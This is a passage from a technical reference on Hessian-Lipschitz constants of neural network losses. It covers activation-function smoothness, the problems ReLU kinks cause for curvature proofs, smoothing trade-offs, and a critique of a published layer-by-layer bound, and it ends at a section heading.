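# Lipschitz Continuity of the Hessian in Neural Network Weights, and Its Role in Generalisation and Optimisation Proofs

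## Gradients, Hessians and what a Lipschitz constant bounds

A function has a Lipschitz continuous Hessian if moving its variables a distance d changes its matrix of second derivatives, the Hessian, by at most a fixed multiple of d. In deep learning theory, the function is usually the loss, the number that training tries to lower, and the variables are the network's weights. Many proofs about how networks train, and how well they do on data they have not seen, assume this condition. Determining whether a given network satisfies it, and with how large a multiple, is much harder than stating it.

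### The network and its loss

A feed-forward network passes an input vector x through L layers. Each layer multiplies the vector it receives by a matrix of weights, then applies a fixed function of one variable, the activation function, to every entry of the result. With weight matrices W₁, …, W_L and activation functions φ₁, …, φ_L, the output is

f_w(x) = φ_L(W_L φ_{L−1}(W_{L−1} ⋯ φ₁(W₁x))).

The vector w collects every entry of every weight matrix. Its length p often runs to millions or billions.

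A loss function ℓ compares the output with the right answer y. Two common choices are the squared error and the cross-entropy, which is the negative logarithm of the probability that the network assigns to the right class. The training loss is the average of ℓ over the n training examples, and the expected loss is its average over the distribution that produced those examples. The generalisation gap is the expected loss minus the training loss. A network that has merely memorised its examples has a small training loss and a large gap. *Robust Fine-Tuning of Deep Neural Networks with Hessian-based Generalization Guarantees* (Ju, Li and Zhang, 2022) uses these definitions.

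The gradient of the loss is the vector of its first derivatives with respect to the p weights. The Hessian H is the p by p matrix of second derivatives. For a unit vector u, uᵀHu is the second derivative, or curvature, of the loss in the direction u. The eigenvalues of H are the curvatures along its eigenvectors, and a negative eigenvalue means that the loss curves downwards in that direction. For a network with a million weights, the matrix has a trillion entries, so proofs work with summaries of it, such as its norm or its trace (the sum of the eigenvalues).

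### Three levels of control

Let g be any function of the weights with a single number as its value. Write ‖·‖ for the length of a vector and, for a matrix, the spectral norm, which is the largest factor by which the matrix can stretch a vector. Each of the following conditions must hold for all pairs of weight vectors w and v:

- g is Lipschitz with constant G: |g(w) − g(v)| ≤ G‖w − v‖.
- The gradient of g is Lipschitz with constant β (beta): ‖∇g(w) − ∇g(v)‖ ≤ β‖w − v‖.
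- The Hessian of g is Lipschitz with constant ρ (rho): ‖∇²g(w) − ∇²g(v)‖ ≤ ρ‖w − v‖.

The constant G limits the slope, β limits the curvature, and ρ limits how fast the curvature can change. In this report, β is the smoothness constant and ρ is the Hessian-Lipschitz constant, and each is the smallest value for which its bound holds.

None of these conditions implies another. The function w² of one variable has β = 2 and ρ = 0, but its slope grows without limit, so no finite G exists. *Optimal Parameter-Free Second-order Acceleration with Inexact Hessians under Generalized Smoothness* (Agafonov, Takáč and colleagues, 2026) constructs a function with a finite β but no finite ρ. Its second derivative is 2 + sin(x²), which always lies between 1 and 3, so β = 3. But the sine oscillates faster as x grows, and the third derivative, 2x cos(x²), has no upper limit. It is about 5 at x = √(2π) and about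 50 at x = √(200π).

That example uses the third derivative, and in general ρ is the largest norm of the third derivative whenever that derivative exists and is continuous. The third derivative at w is an array T with three indices. Fixing a direction u turns it into a matrix T[u], the rate at which the Hessian changes as the weights move along u. The norm of T is the largest spectral norm of T[u] over all u of length one. The change in the Hessian between w and w + u is the integral of T[u] along the segment joining them, so if the norm of T is at most ρ everywhere, the norm of this change is at most ρ‖u‖. Conversely, if the Hessian is Lipschitz with constant ρ and u has length one, the change in the Hessian over a short step tu has norm at most ρt. Dividing this change by t and letting t shrink to zero gives T[u], so the norm of T[u] is at most ρ.

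Carmon, Duchi and colleagues (2017) state the equivalence for derivatives of every order in *Lower Bounds for Finding Stationary Points I*. They also give a convenient form of it, in which it is enough to check that g, restricted to each straight line, has a second derivative with Lipschitz constant ρ. The original definition is still more general, since a Hessian can be Lipschitz and have corners where no third derivative exists.

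### The second-order Taylor expansion

What a finite ρ buys is control over how badly a quadratic approximation can fail. For a step u from w,

g(w + u) = g(w) + ∇g(w)·u + ½ uᵀ∇²g(w)u + R, with |R| ≤ (ρ/6)‖u‖³.

The proof, which Agafonov and colleagues take from Yurii Nesterov's textbook on convex optimisation, integrates twice. After a fraction t of the step, the Hessian has changed by at most ρt‖u‖. Integrating over t from 0 to 1 shows that the gradient at w + u differs from its linear prediction ∇g(w) + ∇²g(w)u by at most (ρ/2)‖u‖². At fraction t, this bound is (ρ/2)t²‖u‖². Integrating this gradient error along the step gives the factor ρ/2 × 1/3 = ρ/6. A shorter argument uses the mean value theorem to evaluate the Hessian at one unknown intermediate point, but it gives the weaker factor ρ/2. The factor 1/6 is the best possible, because the function ρw³/6 expanded at zero attains it exactly.

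A classifier with one weight is a good test of the quadratic approximation. With input 1 and a suitable label, its logistic loss is g(w) = log(1 + eʷ). For a logistic loss with input vector a, *CaCuTe* (2025), a paper on cubic models in optimisation, gives the Hessian-Lipschitz constant ρ = ‖a‖³/(6√3). Here ‖a‖ = 1, so ρ is about 0.0962. At w = −1 the loss is 0.3133, its slope is 0.2689 and its second derivative is 0.1966.

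| Step u | True loss at −1 + u | Quadratic estimate | Error | Bound ρu³/6 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.4741 | 0.4723 | 0.0018 | 0.0020 |
| 1 | 0.6931 | 0.6805 | 0.0126 | 0.0160 |
| 2 | 1.3133 | 1.2444 | 0.0689 | 0.1283 |

Halving the step divides the bound by eight, and the error falls by nearly as much. The bound is tight for small steps because the third derivative at −1 is close to its maximum. At the longest step the bound is almost twice the true error, because the weight has moved through a region where the third derivative is smaller and finally negative. Bounds based on worst-case constants generally loosen in this way as steps get longer, and the effect is stronger in high dimension.

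### The two parts of the loss Hessian

The loss depends on the weights only through the network's output, so the chain rule splits its Hessian in two. For a network with K outputs f₁, …, f_K, *Analytic Insights into Structure and Rank of Neural Network Hessian Maps* (2021) gives the formula

∇²ℓ = Jᵀ(∂²ℓ)J + Σ_c (∂ℓ)_c ∇²f_c.

Here J is the matrix of first derivatives of the outputs with respect to the weights, and ∂ℓ and ∂²ℓ are the gradient and Hessian of the loss with respect to the outputs. The first term, called the Gauss-Newton term, needs only first derivatives of the network. The second contains the model Hessians ∇²f_c, each weighted by the derivative of the loss with respect to that output. For squared error, this weight is the residual, the difference between the output and the target.

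With squared error or cross-entropy, the Gauss-Newton term has no negative eigenvalues, so any negative curvature must come from the term containing the model Hessians. This is presumably why *Convergence Analysis of Newton's Method for Neural Networks in the Overparameterized Limit* (2026), which makes the same split for squared error, calls that term the non-convex contribution. *A New Perspective on Shampoo's Preconditioner* (2024), which studies a method for rescaling gradients, cites earlier findings that the Gauss-Newton term stays close to the full Hessian during training.

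It would be a mistake to conclude that the model Hessian hardly matters for ρ. Consider the smallest possible deep network, with two weights, no activation function and input 1, so that f = w₁w₂. Under the loss ½(w₁w₂ − y)² the Gauss-Newton term is the matrix with rows (w₂², w₁w₂) and (w₁w₂, w₁²). The other part is (w₁w₂ − y) times the matrix with rows (0, 1) and (1, 0), and it vanishes when the network fits the target exactly. Now let the weights move along a direction u, and write f′, f″ and f‴ for the successive derivatives of the output along that line. For squared error the third derivative of the loss is

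3f′f″ + (f − y)f‴.

At a perfect fit the second summand is zero, leaving only the first, which contains the model's curvature f″. Two thirds of the first summand come from the change in the Gauss-Newton term. The other third comes from the model-Hessian term, which is zero at that point but changes when the weights move because the residual starts to grow. A small model-Hessian term therefore does not imply a small ρ.

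### Choices that change the value

Two papers that both assume a "ρ-Lipschitz Hessian" can mean quite different constants, partly because they may use different matrix norms. Carmon et al. and Agafonov et al. use the spectral norm, while Ju et al. use the Frobenius norm, the square root of the sum of the squared entries. The Frobenius norm is never smaller than the spectral norm and can be up to √p times larger. For example, *CaCuTe* gives the spectral-norm constant of (c/3)‖w‖³ as 2c. The Hessian of this function at distance r from the origin has one eigenvalue 2cr and p − 1 eigenvalues equal to cr, so its Frobenius norm is cr√(p + 3). With a million weights, the Frobenius constant is therefore at least 1,000c, about 500 times the spectral one. Using the norm of the full third-derivative array can introduce another factor. *Advancing Wasserstein Convergence Analysis of Score-Based Models*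 (2025) bounds the Frobenius norm of that array by √p times the Frobenius constant of the Hessian, by adding up one slice for each of the p coordinate directions.

The region matters at least as much. In the two-weight network, the third derivative along u is 6u₁u₂(w₂u₁ + w₁u₂), which grows with the weights, so no finite ρ covers the whole plane. Within a ball of radius R around zero, the smallest valid ρ is 3R. The function with second derivative 2 + sin(x²) also has no global constant, but a constant of 20 is enough on the interval from −10 to 10. Agafonov and colleagues study an intermediate condition, under which the constant for short steps from w may grow in proportion to the length of the gradient at w.

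A global constant also covers pairs of points that a proof may never compare. Entesari, Sharifi and Fazlyab (2024), in *Compositional Curvature Bounds for Deep Neural Networks*, fix one of the two points and call the result an anchored Lipschitz constant. For tanh, the global constant is 1, but the constant anchored at 2 is below 0.582. The Taylor bound above compares the Hessian at w only with Hessians elsewhere on the step, so a constant anchored at w would be enough. If a proof adds Gaussian noise to the weights, a constant that holds only within a ball is not enough, because the noise has no maximum length. The proof must also account for the rare draws that land outside the ball.

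Lastly, a Lipschitz constant may apply to the Hessian over all weights or to only one layer's block of it. A block's constant cannot be larger than the full matrix's, because the block is part of that matrix. In the two-weight network, on the ball of radius R, the block for w₁ is the single entry w₂², which changes at a rate of at most 2R when both weights move. The full matrix has constant 3R in the spectral norm and √10·R, about 3.16R, in the Frobenius norm. Ju and colleagues bound one block per layer while letting every layer move. Their result leaves out the blocks that couple two layers, which in the two-weight network contain every nonzero entry of the model Hessian.

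### Smoothness in the weights and in the input

A separate literature on robustness holds the weights fixed and studies the smoothness of a network in its input x, to determine whether a small, deliberately chosen change to an image can alter the predicted class. Entesari and colleagues bound the Lipschitz constant of the first derivative with respect to the input, and use the bound to compute a radius within which the prediction provably cannot change. This constant is the input-space analogue of β, one order below ρ. For a composition h(x) = f(g(x)) in Euclidean norms, they show that the constant for the derivative of h is at most the constant for the derivative of g times the Lipschitz constant of f, plus the constant for the derivative of f times the square of the Lipschitz constant of g. A bound of the same form appears in weight space.

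The values themselves do not carry over from inputs to weights, so a certified input constant for a trained network is little help in estimating its ρ. For example, the two-weight network f = w₁w₂x is linear in x, but its Hessian in the weights has spectral norm |x|. Networks with piecewise-linear activations show the same contrast away from their kinks. *Inter-Layer Hessian Analysis of Neural Networks with DAG Architectures* (2026) draws the distinction for more general layouts, and notes that the weight Hessian can keep mixed curvature between inputs and weights even when the corresponding residual in the activations is zero. In this reference, smoothness always means smoothness in the weights.

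### Why proofs want it, and who proves it

If ρ is finite, a bound on the Hessian at one point implies a weaker bound at nearby points. For example, if the loss has curvature −γ along some direction at w, then the curvature along that direction is at most −γ/2 anywhere within distance γ/(2ρ) of w, and a training algorithm can use it to reduce the loss. Statistical proofs use the same property with a finite grid of weight vectors. They show that the average Hessian over the sample is close to its expected value at each grid point, then use ρ to bound the error between grid points.

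The Taylor bound applies most directly to random noise. If independent Gaussian noise with mean zero and variance σ² is added to each weight and the loss is averaged over the noise, the gradient term cancels, the quadratic term becomes σ²/2 times the trace of the Hessian, and the remainder is at most ρ/6 times the average cubed length of the noise. *Noise Stability Optimization for Finding Flat Minima* (Zhang, Li and Ju, 2023) uses this expansion to build a PAC-Bayes bound, a type of generalisation guarantee for randomly perturbed weights. An intermediate claim in its appendix omits the factor ½ from the quadratic term, though the lemma the paper then uses includes it. Without that factor, the error would be of order σ² rather than σ³.

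Zhang and colleagues assume that the Hessian of the loss is Lipschitz within a ball of weights of radius r, but their theorem does not specify which networks satisfy this assumption or how large the constant is. Ju and colleagues instead derive an explicit constant layer by layer, assuming that the activation functions and the loss have Lipschitz first and second derivatives. This constant contains the product of the layers' spectral norms, so it grows with the weights and is finite only where they are bounded. The advantage of Ju and colleagues' approach is that readers can check its assumptions, which concern functions of one variable and, for the loss, of a few.

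## Which activation functions have a Lipschitz second derivative

A network with activation function φ, a single weight w and input x has output φ(wx), whose third derivative with respect to w is x³φ‴(wx). Its Hessian is therefore Lipschitz with constant κ₂|x|³, where κ₂ is the largest absolute value of φ‴. Deeper networks also involve κ₀ and κ₁, the largest absolute values of φ′ and φ″, because the chain rule multiplies derivatives from different layers. Ju and colleagues require all three constants to be finite. If φ‴ is undefined at some points, κ₂ is instead the Lipschitz constant of φ″, which is infinite if φ″ has a jump.

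### The constants of smooth activation functions

The sigmoid S(x) = 1/(1 + e⁻ˣ) has derivative q = S(1 − S), which reaches its maximum of 1/4 at x = 0. The second derivative is S″ = q(1 − 2S), with a maximum of √3/18, about 0.096. The third derivative, q(1 − 6q), ranges from −1/8 at x = 0 to 1/24, so S″ is Lipschitz with constant κ₂ = 1/8.

The constants for tanh and softplus follow from those of the sigmoid S. Replacing φ(x) by cφ(sx), with c and s positive, multiplies the bound on the kth derivative by csᵏ. Since tanh(x) = 2S(2x) − 1, its κ₀, κ₁ and κ₂ are 4, 8 and 16 times those of the sigmoid. The derivative of softplus, log(1 + eˣ), is the sigmoid, so its κ₁ and κ₂ are the sigmoid's κ₀ and κ₁.

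GELU is xΦ(x), where Φ is the cumulative distribution function of the standard normal distribution and p is its density. The first three derivatives of GELU are Φ + xp, (2 − x²)p and (x³ − 4x)p. SiLU, also known as swish, is xS(x), where S is the logistic sigmoid. The first three derivatives of SiLU are S + xS′, 2S′ + xS″ and 3S″ + xS‴. Each derivative reaches its maximum where the next derivative is zero.

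| Activation | κ₀ | κ₁ | κ₂ | Where φ‴ peaks, or what fails |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sigmoid | 0.25 | 0.096 | 0.125 | x = 0 |
| Tanh | 1 | 0.770 | 2 | x = 0 |
| Softplus | 1 | 0.25 | 0.096 | x = ±1.32 |
| GELU | 1.129 | 0.798 | 0.779 | x = ±0.79 |
| SiLU | 1.100 | 0.5 | 0.308 | x = ±1.03 |
| ReLU, leaky ReLU | 1 | none | none | φ′ jumps at 0 |
| ELU (with α = 1) | 1 | 1 | none | φ″ jumps at 0 |
| Squared ReLU | none | 2 | none | φ″ jumps at 0 |

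Ju and colleagues list constants for three of these functions. Their bound of 1/4 for the sigmoid is correct, and their bound of 1.242 for GELU is valid but loose. They bound all three constants of tanh by 1, which is wrong, because the third derivative of tanh at zero is −2. Their theorem requires only that the constants be finite, so it still holds with 2 in place of 1.

Tanh and the sigmoid differ only by scaling and shifting, so a tanh network can reproduce a sigmoid network exactly with different weights and biases. The sixteenfold difference in their κ₂ values therefore matters only together with the size of the weights, and the table is not a ranking of activation functions.

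The GELU and SiLU rows are the relevant ones for most large language models. BERT, GPT-2 and GPT-3 use GELU. The Llama, Qwen and DeepSeek families use SwiGLU, which applies SiLU to one linear function of the layer's input and multiplies the result by another. The developers of the leading closed models generally do not publish which activation they use. The theory does not quite cover SwiGLU, which is a function of two variables, SiLU(a)·b. Its third derivative in a is b·SiLU‴(a), so the bound of 0.308 on |SiLU‴| gives a finite constant only where b stays bounded. Attention and normalisation layers raise separate difficulties.

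### Where ReLU and its relatives fail

ReLU, leaky ReLU, ELU and squared ReLU do not have Lipschitz second derivatives, because the slope or the second derivative of each one jumps at zero. The slope of ReLU, which is max(0, x), jumps from 0 to 1, and the slope of leaky ReLU jumps from a small positive value to 1. ELU equals x for positive x and α(eˣ − 1) otherwise. With α = 1 its slope is continuous, but its second derivative drops from 1 to 0. With any other α, the slope itself jumps. The second derivative of squared ReLU jumps from 0 to 2, and the function's slope grows without limit as x increases.

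These jumps carry over to the loss. *Inter-Layer Hessian Analysis of Neural Networks with DAG Architectures* gives the example F(w) = ½(ReLU(w) − 1)². Its slope is 0 for negative w and w − 1 for positive w. The slope therefore jumps from 0 to −1 at zero, and neither β nor ρ exists on any interval around zero. With ELU or squared ReLU in place of ReLU, β exists on bounded intervals, but ρ still does not exist on any interval around zero.

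To the right of the kink, F equals the quadratic ½(w − 1)², so its Taylor expansion there is exact. Continued past the kink, the expansion gives 0.605 at w = −0.1 and about 0.510 at w = −0.01, while the true loss is 0.5 at both points. The error shrinks in proportion to the distance past the kink, but if ρ were finite, it would have to shrink with the cube of the step.

The kink also affects how many samples learning requires. In *The Sample Complexity of One-Hidden-Layer Neural Networks*, Vardi, Shamir and Srebro (2022) study networks with bounds on the length of the output weight vector and the spectral norm of the hidden weights. They prove that if the activation has a kink at zero and the input dimension is high enough, the number of points these networks can label in every possible way grows in proportion to the width. Bounds on these norms alone therefore cannot give a guarantee that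 is independent of width. They prove that such a guarantee does exist for activations whose Taylor coefficients decay fast enough, including suitably smoothed versions of ReLU. This condition is much stronger than a Lipschitz second derivative.

### What Hessian software reports for a ReLU network

Libraries such as PyTorch compute derivatives by automatic differentiation, which applies the chain rule to each operation in turn. For ReLU they take the second derivative to be zero everywhere, including at the kink. If no unit's input is exactly at the kink for any example in the batch, the Hessian they compute is the true Hessian of the batch loss at those weights.

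That Hessian contains a term that couples the layers, in addition to the Gauss-Newton term. *Rethinking Activation Functions* (2026) derives it for a network with two weight matrices, A and B, and a fixed pattern of active units. Changing both matrices at once, by ΔA and ΔB, gives the output a second derivative of 2ΔB·D·ΔA·x, where the diagonal matrix D marks the active units. Within either matrix's own block, the Hessian equals the Gauss-Newton term. *Model Merging* (2026) omits the coupling between layers by setting the second derivative of a ReLU network with respect to its weights to zero almost everywhere. Only the second derivative with respect to the input is zero almost everywhere, as the two-weight network w₁w₂x already showed.

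The software's Hessian still omits the kinks, which add curvature to the average over many examples. Suppose a unit's input is z + w, where w is a weight and z has a standard normal distribution over the data. For any single example, the second derivative of ReLU(z + w) in w is zero except at one point, so the software returns zero. But when w increases from 0 by a small δ, a fraction of about 0.4δ of the examples cross their kinks, and their outputs exceed the linear prediction by δ/2 on average. The average output therefore has second derivative 0.399 at w = 0, which is the standard normal density at 0.

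Itin (2026), in *Finite-step statistical mechanics of scale-invariant learning*, proves a general version of this. If the input to a unit has density p(0) at the kink, a quadratic model built from the software's derivatives misses a term δ²p(0)/2 on average. This term is of the same order as the curvature term, so shorter steps do not make it relatively smaller. The result concerns averages over many examples. With a fixed finite batch and a short enough step, no unit crosses its kink and the software's quadratic model is correct.

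For very small networks, the part of the Hessian that software misses has a closed form. *Gradient Descent on Two ReLU Neurons* (2026) gives the Hessian of the expected loss when two ReLU neurons learn to match two others. The diagonal block for each neuron is half the identity matrix plus terms of size sin θ·‖v‖/(2π‖w‖), where w is that neuron's weight vector, v is another neuron's and θ is the angle between them. Averaging the software's Hessian over Gaussian inputs would give only the half identity in these blocks. The full formula implies that the expected loss has a Lipschitz Hessian on any bounded region that keeps both neurons' weights away from zero, even though ReLU has a kink. The factor 1/‖w‖ rules out any finite Lipschitz constant near zero weights.

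Proofs for more general networks have given weaker results. For non-smooth activations, *Recovery Guarantees for One-hidden-layer Neural Networks* (2017) bounds the difference between the sample Hessian at weights near the true weights and the expected Hessian at the true weights. Apart from sampling error, the bound grows with the square root of the distance between the two weight vectors. The slope of a square root is infinite at zero, so the bound gives no Lipschitz constant ρ.

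Itin measured the missing curvature in networks trained on the image dataset CIFAR-10 by comparing the change in the loss along a training step with the quadratic prediction. In a thin ReLU network trained with stochastic gradient descent, between 1.3% and 6.3% of units changed sign during a step, and the software's Hessian overestimated the curvature along the step by 7 to 12%. This discrepancy remained when Itin shortened the step sixteenfold. In one run of a larger ReLU network, the overestimate was about fourfold, but this figure is less certain because two estimates of the sharpest curvature in that run were inconsistent. Replacing ReLU with softplus reduced the short-step error to about 1% or less in both networks.

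Omitting the spike in ReLU's second derivative can even spoil ordinary gradients. Rowan (2025), in *On the failure of ReLU activation for physics-informed machine learning*, trained a network of 50 ReLU units to solve a one-dimensional differential equation. The training objective contained the slope of the output with respect to the input, so its gradient in the weights involved the second derivative of ReLU. PyTorch dropped the spike at the kink, and training settled on a wrong solution. Gradients computed by finite differences gave a much better solution, and squared ReLU performed as well as tanh. Squared ReLU was enough because the gradient needed only a second derivative of the activation, but a Hessian-Lipschitz proof needs one more order of smoothness.

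### Smoothing the ReLU and its price

The simplest remedy is to replace ReLU with a smooth function close to it, such as softplus with sharpness s:

ReLUₛ(x) = log(1 + eˢˣ)/s.

This function always lies above ReLU, with the largest gap, (log 2)/s, at zero. By the scaling rule, κ₀ stays at 1, κ₁ = s/4 and κ₂ = √3s²/18, about 0.096s². *A Derandomization Framework for Structure Discovery* (2025) uses this function to meet a Hessian-Lipschitz assumption and gives κ₂ as √3s²/9, which is valid but twice the smallest possible value.

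| Sharpness s | Largest error | κ₁ | κ₂ |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.693 | 0.25 | 0.096 |
| 10 | 0.069 | 2.5 | 9.6 |
| 100 | 0.007 | 25 | 962 |

Making the approximation ten times more accurate therefore makes κ₂ a hundred times larger. Other smoothings have the same trade-off. *Improved Performance of Stochastic Gradients with Gaussian Smoothing* (2023) gives the closed form of ReLU averaged over Gaussian noise in its input. For a largest error of e, κ₂ is about 0.039/e² for this version and 0.046/e² for softplus. A proof about the smoothed network therefore does not become a proof about the ReLU network as s grows, because the constants diverge. *Towards Robust Explanations for Deep Neural Networks* (2020) finds the same divergence in a softplus bound on curvature with respect to the input.

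The bound from κ₂ is a worst case, however. Itin shows that when a unit's input varies over the data with density p, the average error left after the quadratic term is at most |δ|³/6 times the largest slope of p, whatever the sharpness. For a standard normal input this is about 0.04|δ|³, while the bound from κ₂ at s = 100 is about 160|δ|³, some 4,000 times larger. Consistent with this, softplus removed the kink effect in Itin's experiments even when it was so sharp that a typical training step moved a unit's input by one to four times the width of the rounded corner.

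### Proofs that keep the ReLU

Ju and colleagues leave ReLU networks to future work. They suggest smoothed analysis, which here would mean adding a little random noise to the weights and showing that the loss is then likely to be differentiable at the perturbed weights. This is easy to show, since continuous noise lands exactly on a kink with probability zero, but it proves only that the Hessian exists there. The Taylor argument also needs the Hessian to change slowly along the whole step. The probability that a step of length δ crosses an example's kink is proportional to δ, and the error from a crossing is also proportional to δ. The expected error is therefore of order δ², as large as the term the proof needs to keep, unless few inputs lie near the kinks.

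Ju and colleagues tested their Hessian approximation on ResNet-18 and ResNet-50, which are ReLU networks, and it predicted the effect of random weight noise to within 3%. Itin found larger discrepancies for training steps, which are not random directions, so the two results are compatible.

A related approach assumes that the trained weights leave no unit at its kink. *Generalization in Nonlinear Least Squares via Learned Feature Geometry* (2026) shows that, for a network with one hidden layer and no biases, this condition holds at every nonzero training input exactly when the output at those inputs is twice differentiable in the weights. A minimum can violate the condition. For example, ½(a·ReLU(w))² + (λ/2)(a² + w²) with λ > 0 has a strict minimum at a = w = 0, where the output a·ReLU(w) is not twice differentiable. The condition must therefore be assumed, but it can be checked at the trained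 weights. *Does Flatness imply Generalization for Logistic Loss in Univariate Two-Layer ReLU Network?* (2025) similarly restricts its analysis to twice-differentiable points. Neither restriction controls the Hessian beyond the nearest kink.

Averaging the loss over Gaussian noise in the weights also avoids the problem. The averaged loss is ℓ_σ(w) = E[ℓ(w + σz)], where the entries of z are independent standard normal variables. *DPlis* (2021), a method for private training, relies on ℓ_σ having a finite β even when ℓ does not, and *Gaussian Loss Smoothing Enables Certified Training with Tight Convex Relaxations* (2024) notes that ℓ_σ is infinitely differentiable. In *On the Local Minima of the Empirical Risk* (2018), the rough part of a function contributes a term to β that grows as 1/σ and a term to ρ that grows as 1/σ².

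Stein's lemma gives explicit constants by moving derivatives from the loss to the Gaussian density. If the slope of ℓ never exceeds G, the third derivative of ℓ_σ along a unit vector u is E[(u·∇ℓ(w + σz))(ζ² − 1)]/σ², where ζ = u·z is standard normal. Since E|ζ² − 1| is about 0.97, ρ is at most 0.97G/σ², regardless of the number of weights. Deep networks usually have no such global bound G. But if the loss lies between 0 and C, as the theorem of Ju and colleagues assumes, moving all three derivatives gives ρ ≤ 0.76C/σ³, with no condition on the activation function.

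This bound applies only to the averaged loss. Where G exists, the original loss can still differ from the averaged loss by up to Gσ√p, and the Taylor expansion was meant to bound that difference. Averaging the software's Hessian over noisy copies of the weights does not give the Hessian of ℓ_σ. For a single ReLU, that average is zero, while the smoothed ReLU's second derivative at the kink is 0.399/σ. *SmoothHess* (2023) avoids this error for Hessians with respect to the input by using Stein's lemma, which needs only gradients.

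Generalised derivatives can be used without changing the network or the loss. The Clarke gradient of a Lipschitz function at a kink is the set of all weighted averages of the limits of nearby gradients. For ReLU at zero, it is the interval from 0 to 1. *Computation of Generalized Derivatives for Abs-Smooth Functions by Backward Mode Algorithmic Differentiation* (2024) proves that backpropagation through a feed-forward ReLU network returns a member of this set if the software treats the kink consistently across a batch. This result covers only first derivatives. A Clarke version of the Hessian requires a Lipschitz gradient, which the function F above does not have.

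*Why Smooth Stability Assumptions Fail for ReLU Learning* (2025) proposes a substitute assumption for proofs about training. It bounds the Clarke derivative of the weight update map, w − η∇ℓ(w), where η is the learning rate, only in the region that training visits. This limits how fast two nearby training runs can separate. But for ReLU networks the map is Lipschitz only away from the kinks, so the assumption generally fails when training crosses one.

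Distribution theory can handle the kinks because it gives meaning to spikes such as the second derivative of ReLU. *Eigenvalues of the Hessian in Deep Learning* (2026) splits the generalised Hessian of a ReLU network into the ordinary Hessian and a singular part located on the kinks. *Towards Robust Explanations for Deep Neural Networks* integrates such a Hessian, taken with respect to the input, and the spikes contribute finite amounts to the integral. The integral can then bound the total change in a gradient along a path, but not the curvature at a point, because a spike has no finite height. It therefore gives neither β nor ρ.

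## Deriving the constant for a deep network, layer by layer

The constants κ₀, κ₁ and κ₂ describe a single activation function. To bound ρ for a whole network, we must follow a change in the weights through every layer and add up its effect on the second derivatives. Ju and colleagues do this in Proposition A.5 of their paper for the block of the loss Hessian that belongs to one layer. Their explicit constant, G, is about 10²⁸ for a small three-layer network. The same chain rule, applied along a straight line in weight space, gives a bound more than twenty orders of magnitude smaller. Almost all of the difference comes from how G depends on width. G also grows exponentially with depth, as does the true worst-case constant.

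### Outputs, Jacobians, Hessians

Let z₀ = x be the input and z_j = φ_j(W_j z_{j−1}) the output of layer j. Suppose every weight matrix W_h changes to W_h + U_h. Let Π_j be the product of spectral norms ‖W₁‖⋯‖W_j‖, and let D_j be the sum of the relative changes ‖U_h‖/‖W_h‖ over layers 1 to j. Ju and colleagues bound three quantities in turn, each by induction over the layers.

The change in a layer's output comes first. They take this bound from earlier work by Neyshabur, Bhojanapalli and Srebro:

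‖Δz_j‖ ≤ (1 + 1/L)^j κ₀^j ‖x‖ Π_j D_j.

Layer h stretches a vector by at most κ₀‖W_h‖. If only layer h changes, the bound on the change in output has ‖U_h‖ in place of ‖W_h‖. Summing these bounds over the layers gives D_j. The factor (1 + 1/L)^j allows for growth in the other matrices, and is at most e because j ≤ L.

Next comes the Jacobian, the matrix of first derivatives of z_j with respect to the weights in W_i. For a single weight w in W_i, the chain rule gives

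∂z_{j+1}/∂w = φ′(W_{j+1}z_j) ⊙ (W_{j+1} ∂z_j/∂w),

where ⊙ multiplies two vectors entry by entry. When the weights move, the slopes φ′ change at a rate limited by κ₁, and the derivative from the layer below changes by the amount already bounded. Each layer therefore adds one new term to those it inherits. The result is

‖Δ(∂z_j/∂W_i)‖_F ≤ (j − i + 2)(1 + 1/L)^{3j} κ₁κ₀^{2j−1} (d_{i−1}⋯d_j)(‖x‖Π_j/‖W_i‖) · ‖x‖Π_j D_j,

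where d_l is the width of layer l and d₀ is the input dimension.

The last step differentiates again. For two weights w and v in W_i,

∂²z_{j+1}/∂w∂v = φ″ ⊙ (W_{j+1}∂z_j/∂w) ⊙ (W_{j+1}∂z_j/∂v) + φ′ ⊙ (W_{j+1}∂²z_j/∂w∂v).

Five factors on the right-hand side change when the weights change: φ″, the two first derivatives, φ′, and the second derivative from the layer below. In a common unit, with k = j − i + 2, Ju and colleagues bound the change in φ″ by 1, the changes in the two first derivatives and φ′ by k each, and the change in the second derivative by (3/2)k². The total, 1 + 3k + (3/2)k², is less than (3/2)(k + 1)², so the induction continues to the next layer.

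### The constant G

With i = 1 and j = L, the count k is L + 1. Ju and colleagues conclude that the Frobenius norm of the change in any layer's block of the loss Hessian is at most G‖U‖_F, with

G = (3/2)(L+1)² e⁶ κ₂κ₁²κ₀^{3(L+1)} · (‖x‖ · d₀d₁⋯d_L · ‖W₁‖⋯‖W_L‖)³ · max_i(1/‖W_i‖²) · Σ_h 1/‖W_h‖.

Here ‖x‖ is the largest input norm, and each κ is the maximum over all the activation functions and the loss, or 1 if that maximum is less than 1.

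The factor (3/2)(L+1)² is the number of terms from the induction, and e⁶ bounds (1 + 1/L)^{6L}. The product κ₂κ₁² is a simplification. Each term in the exact third derivative contains either one factor φ‴ or up to two factors φ″, but not both. The product covers every case only because each constant is at least 1.

The spectral norms appear cubed because a third derivative involves three small changes to the weights, each of which propagates through the network. Two of the changes replace W_i in layer i, which gives the division by ‖W_i‖². The third can be in any layer, which gives the sum of 1/‖W_h‖. The power of κ₀ has the same origin. The induction as written gives κ₀^{3L−3} for the network's output. Treating the loss as one more layer gives κ₀^{3L}, the power used elsewhere in the paper, so the exponent 3(L+1) in G is three larger than necessary.

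The proof needs two conditions that the proposition does not list. The first bound, on the change in the outputs, requires each ‖U_h‖ to be at most ‖W_h‖/L. Without some such limit the conclusion is false. One counterexample is the two-weight network w₁w₂ at w₁ = w₂ = 1, with the logistic loss log(1 + e^{w₁w₂}). Moving to w₁ = 0 and w₂ = s makes the w₁ block of the Hessian s²/4, which exceeds any fixed multiple of the distance moved when s is large. The proof also assumes that activation functions are zero at zero, since it bounds ‖φ(a)‖ by κ₀‖a‖. Tanh, GELU and SiLU satisfy this, but the sigmoid, one of the listed examples, does not. Subtracting 1/2 from the sigmoid fixes the argument, and biases in the next layer can absorb the shift.

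In a three-layer network, let every dimension be 100 and let the input norm, the spectral norms and the κ constants all be 1. The count then contributes a factor of 24, e⁶ contributes 403.4, the widths contribute 10²⁴ and the sum contributes 3. The product of these factors is 2.9 × 10²⁸.

### Moving the weights along a line

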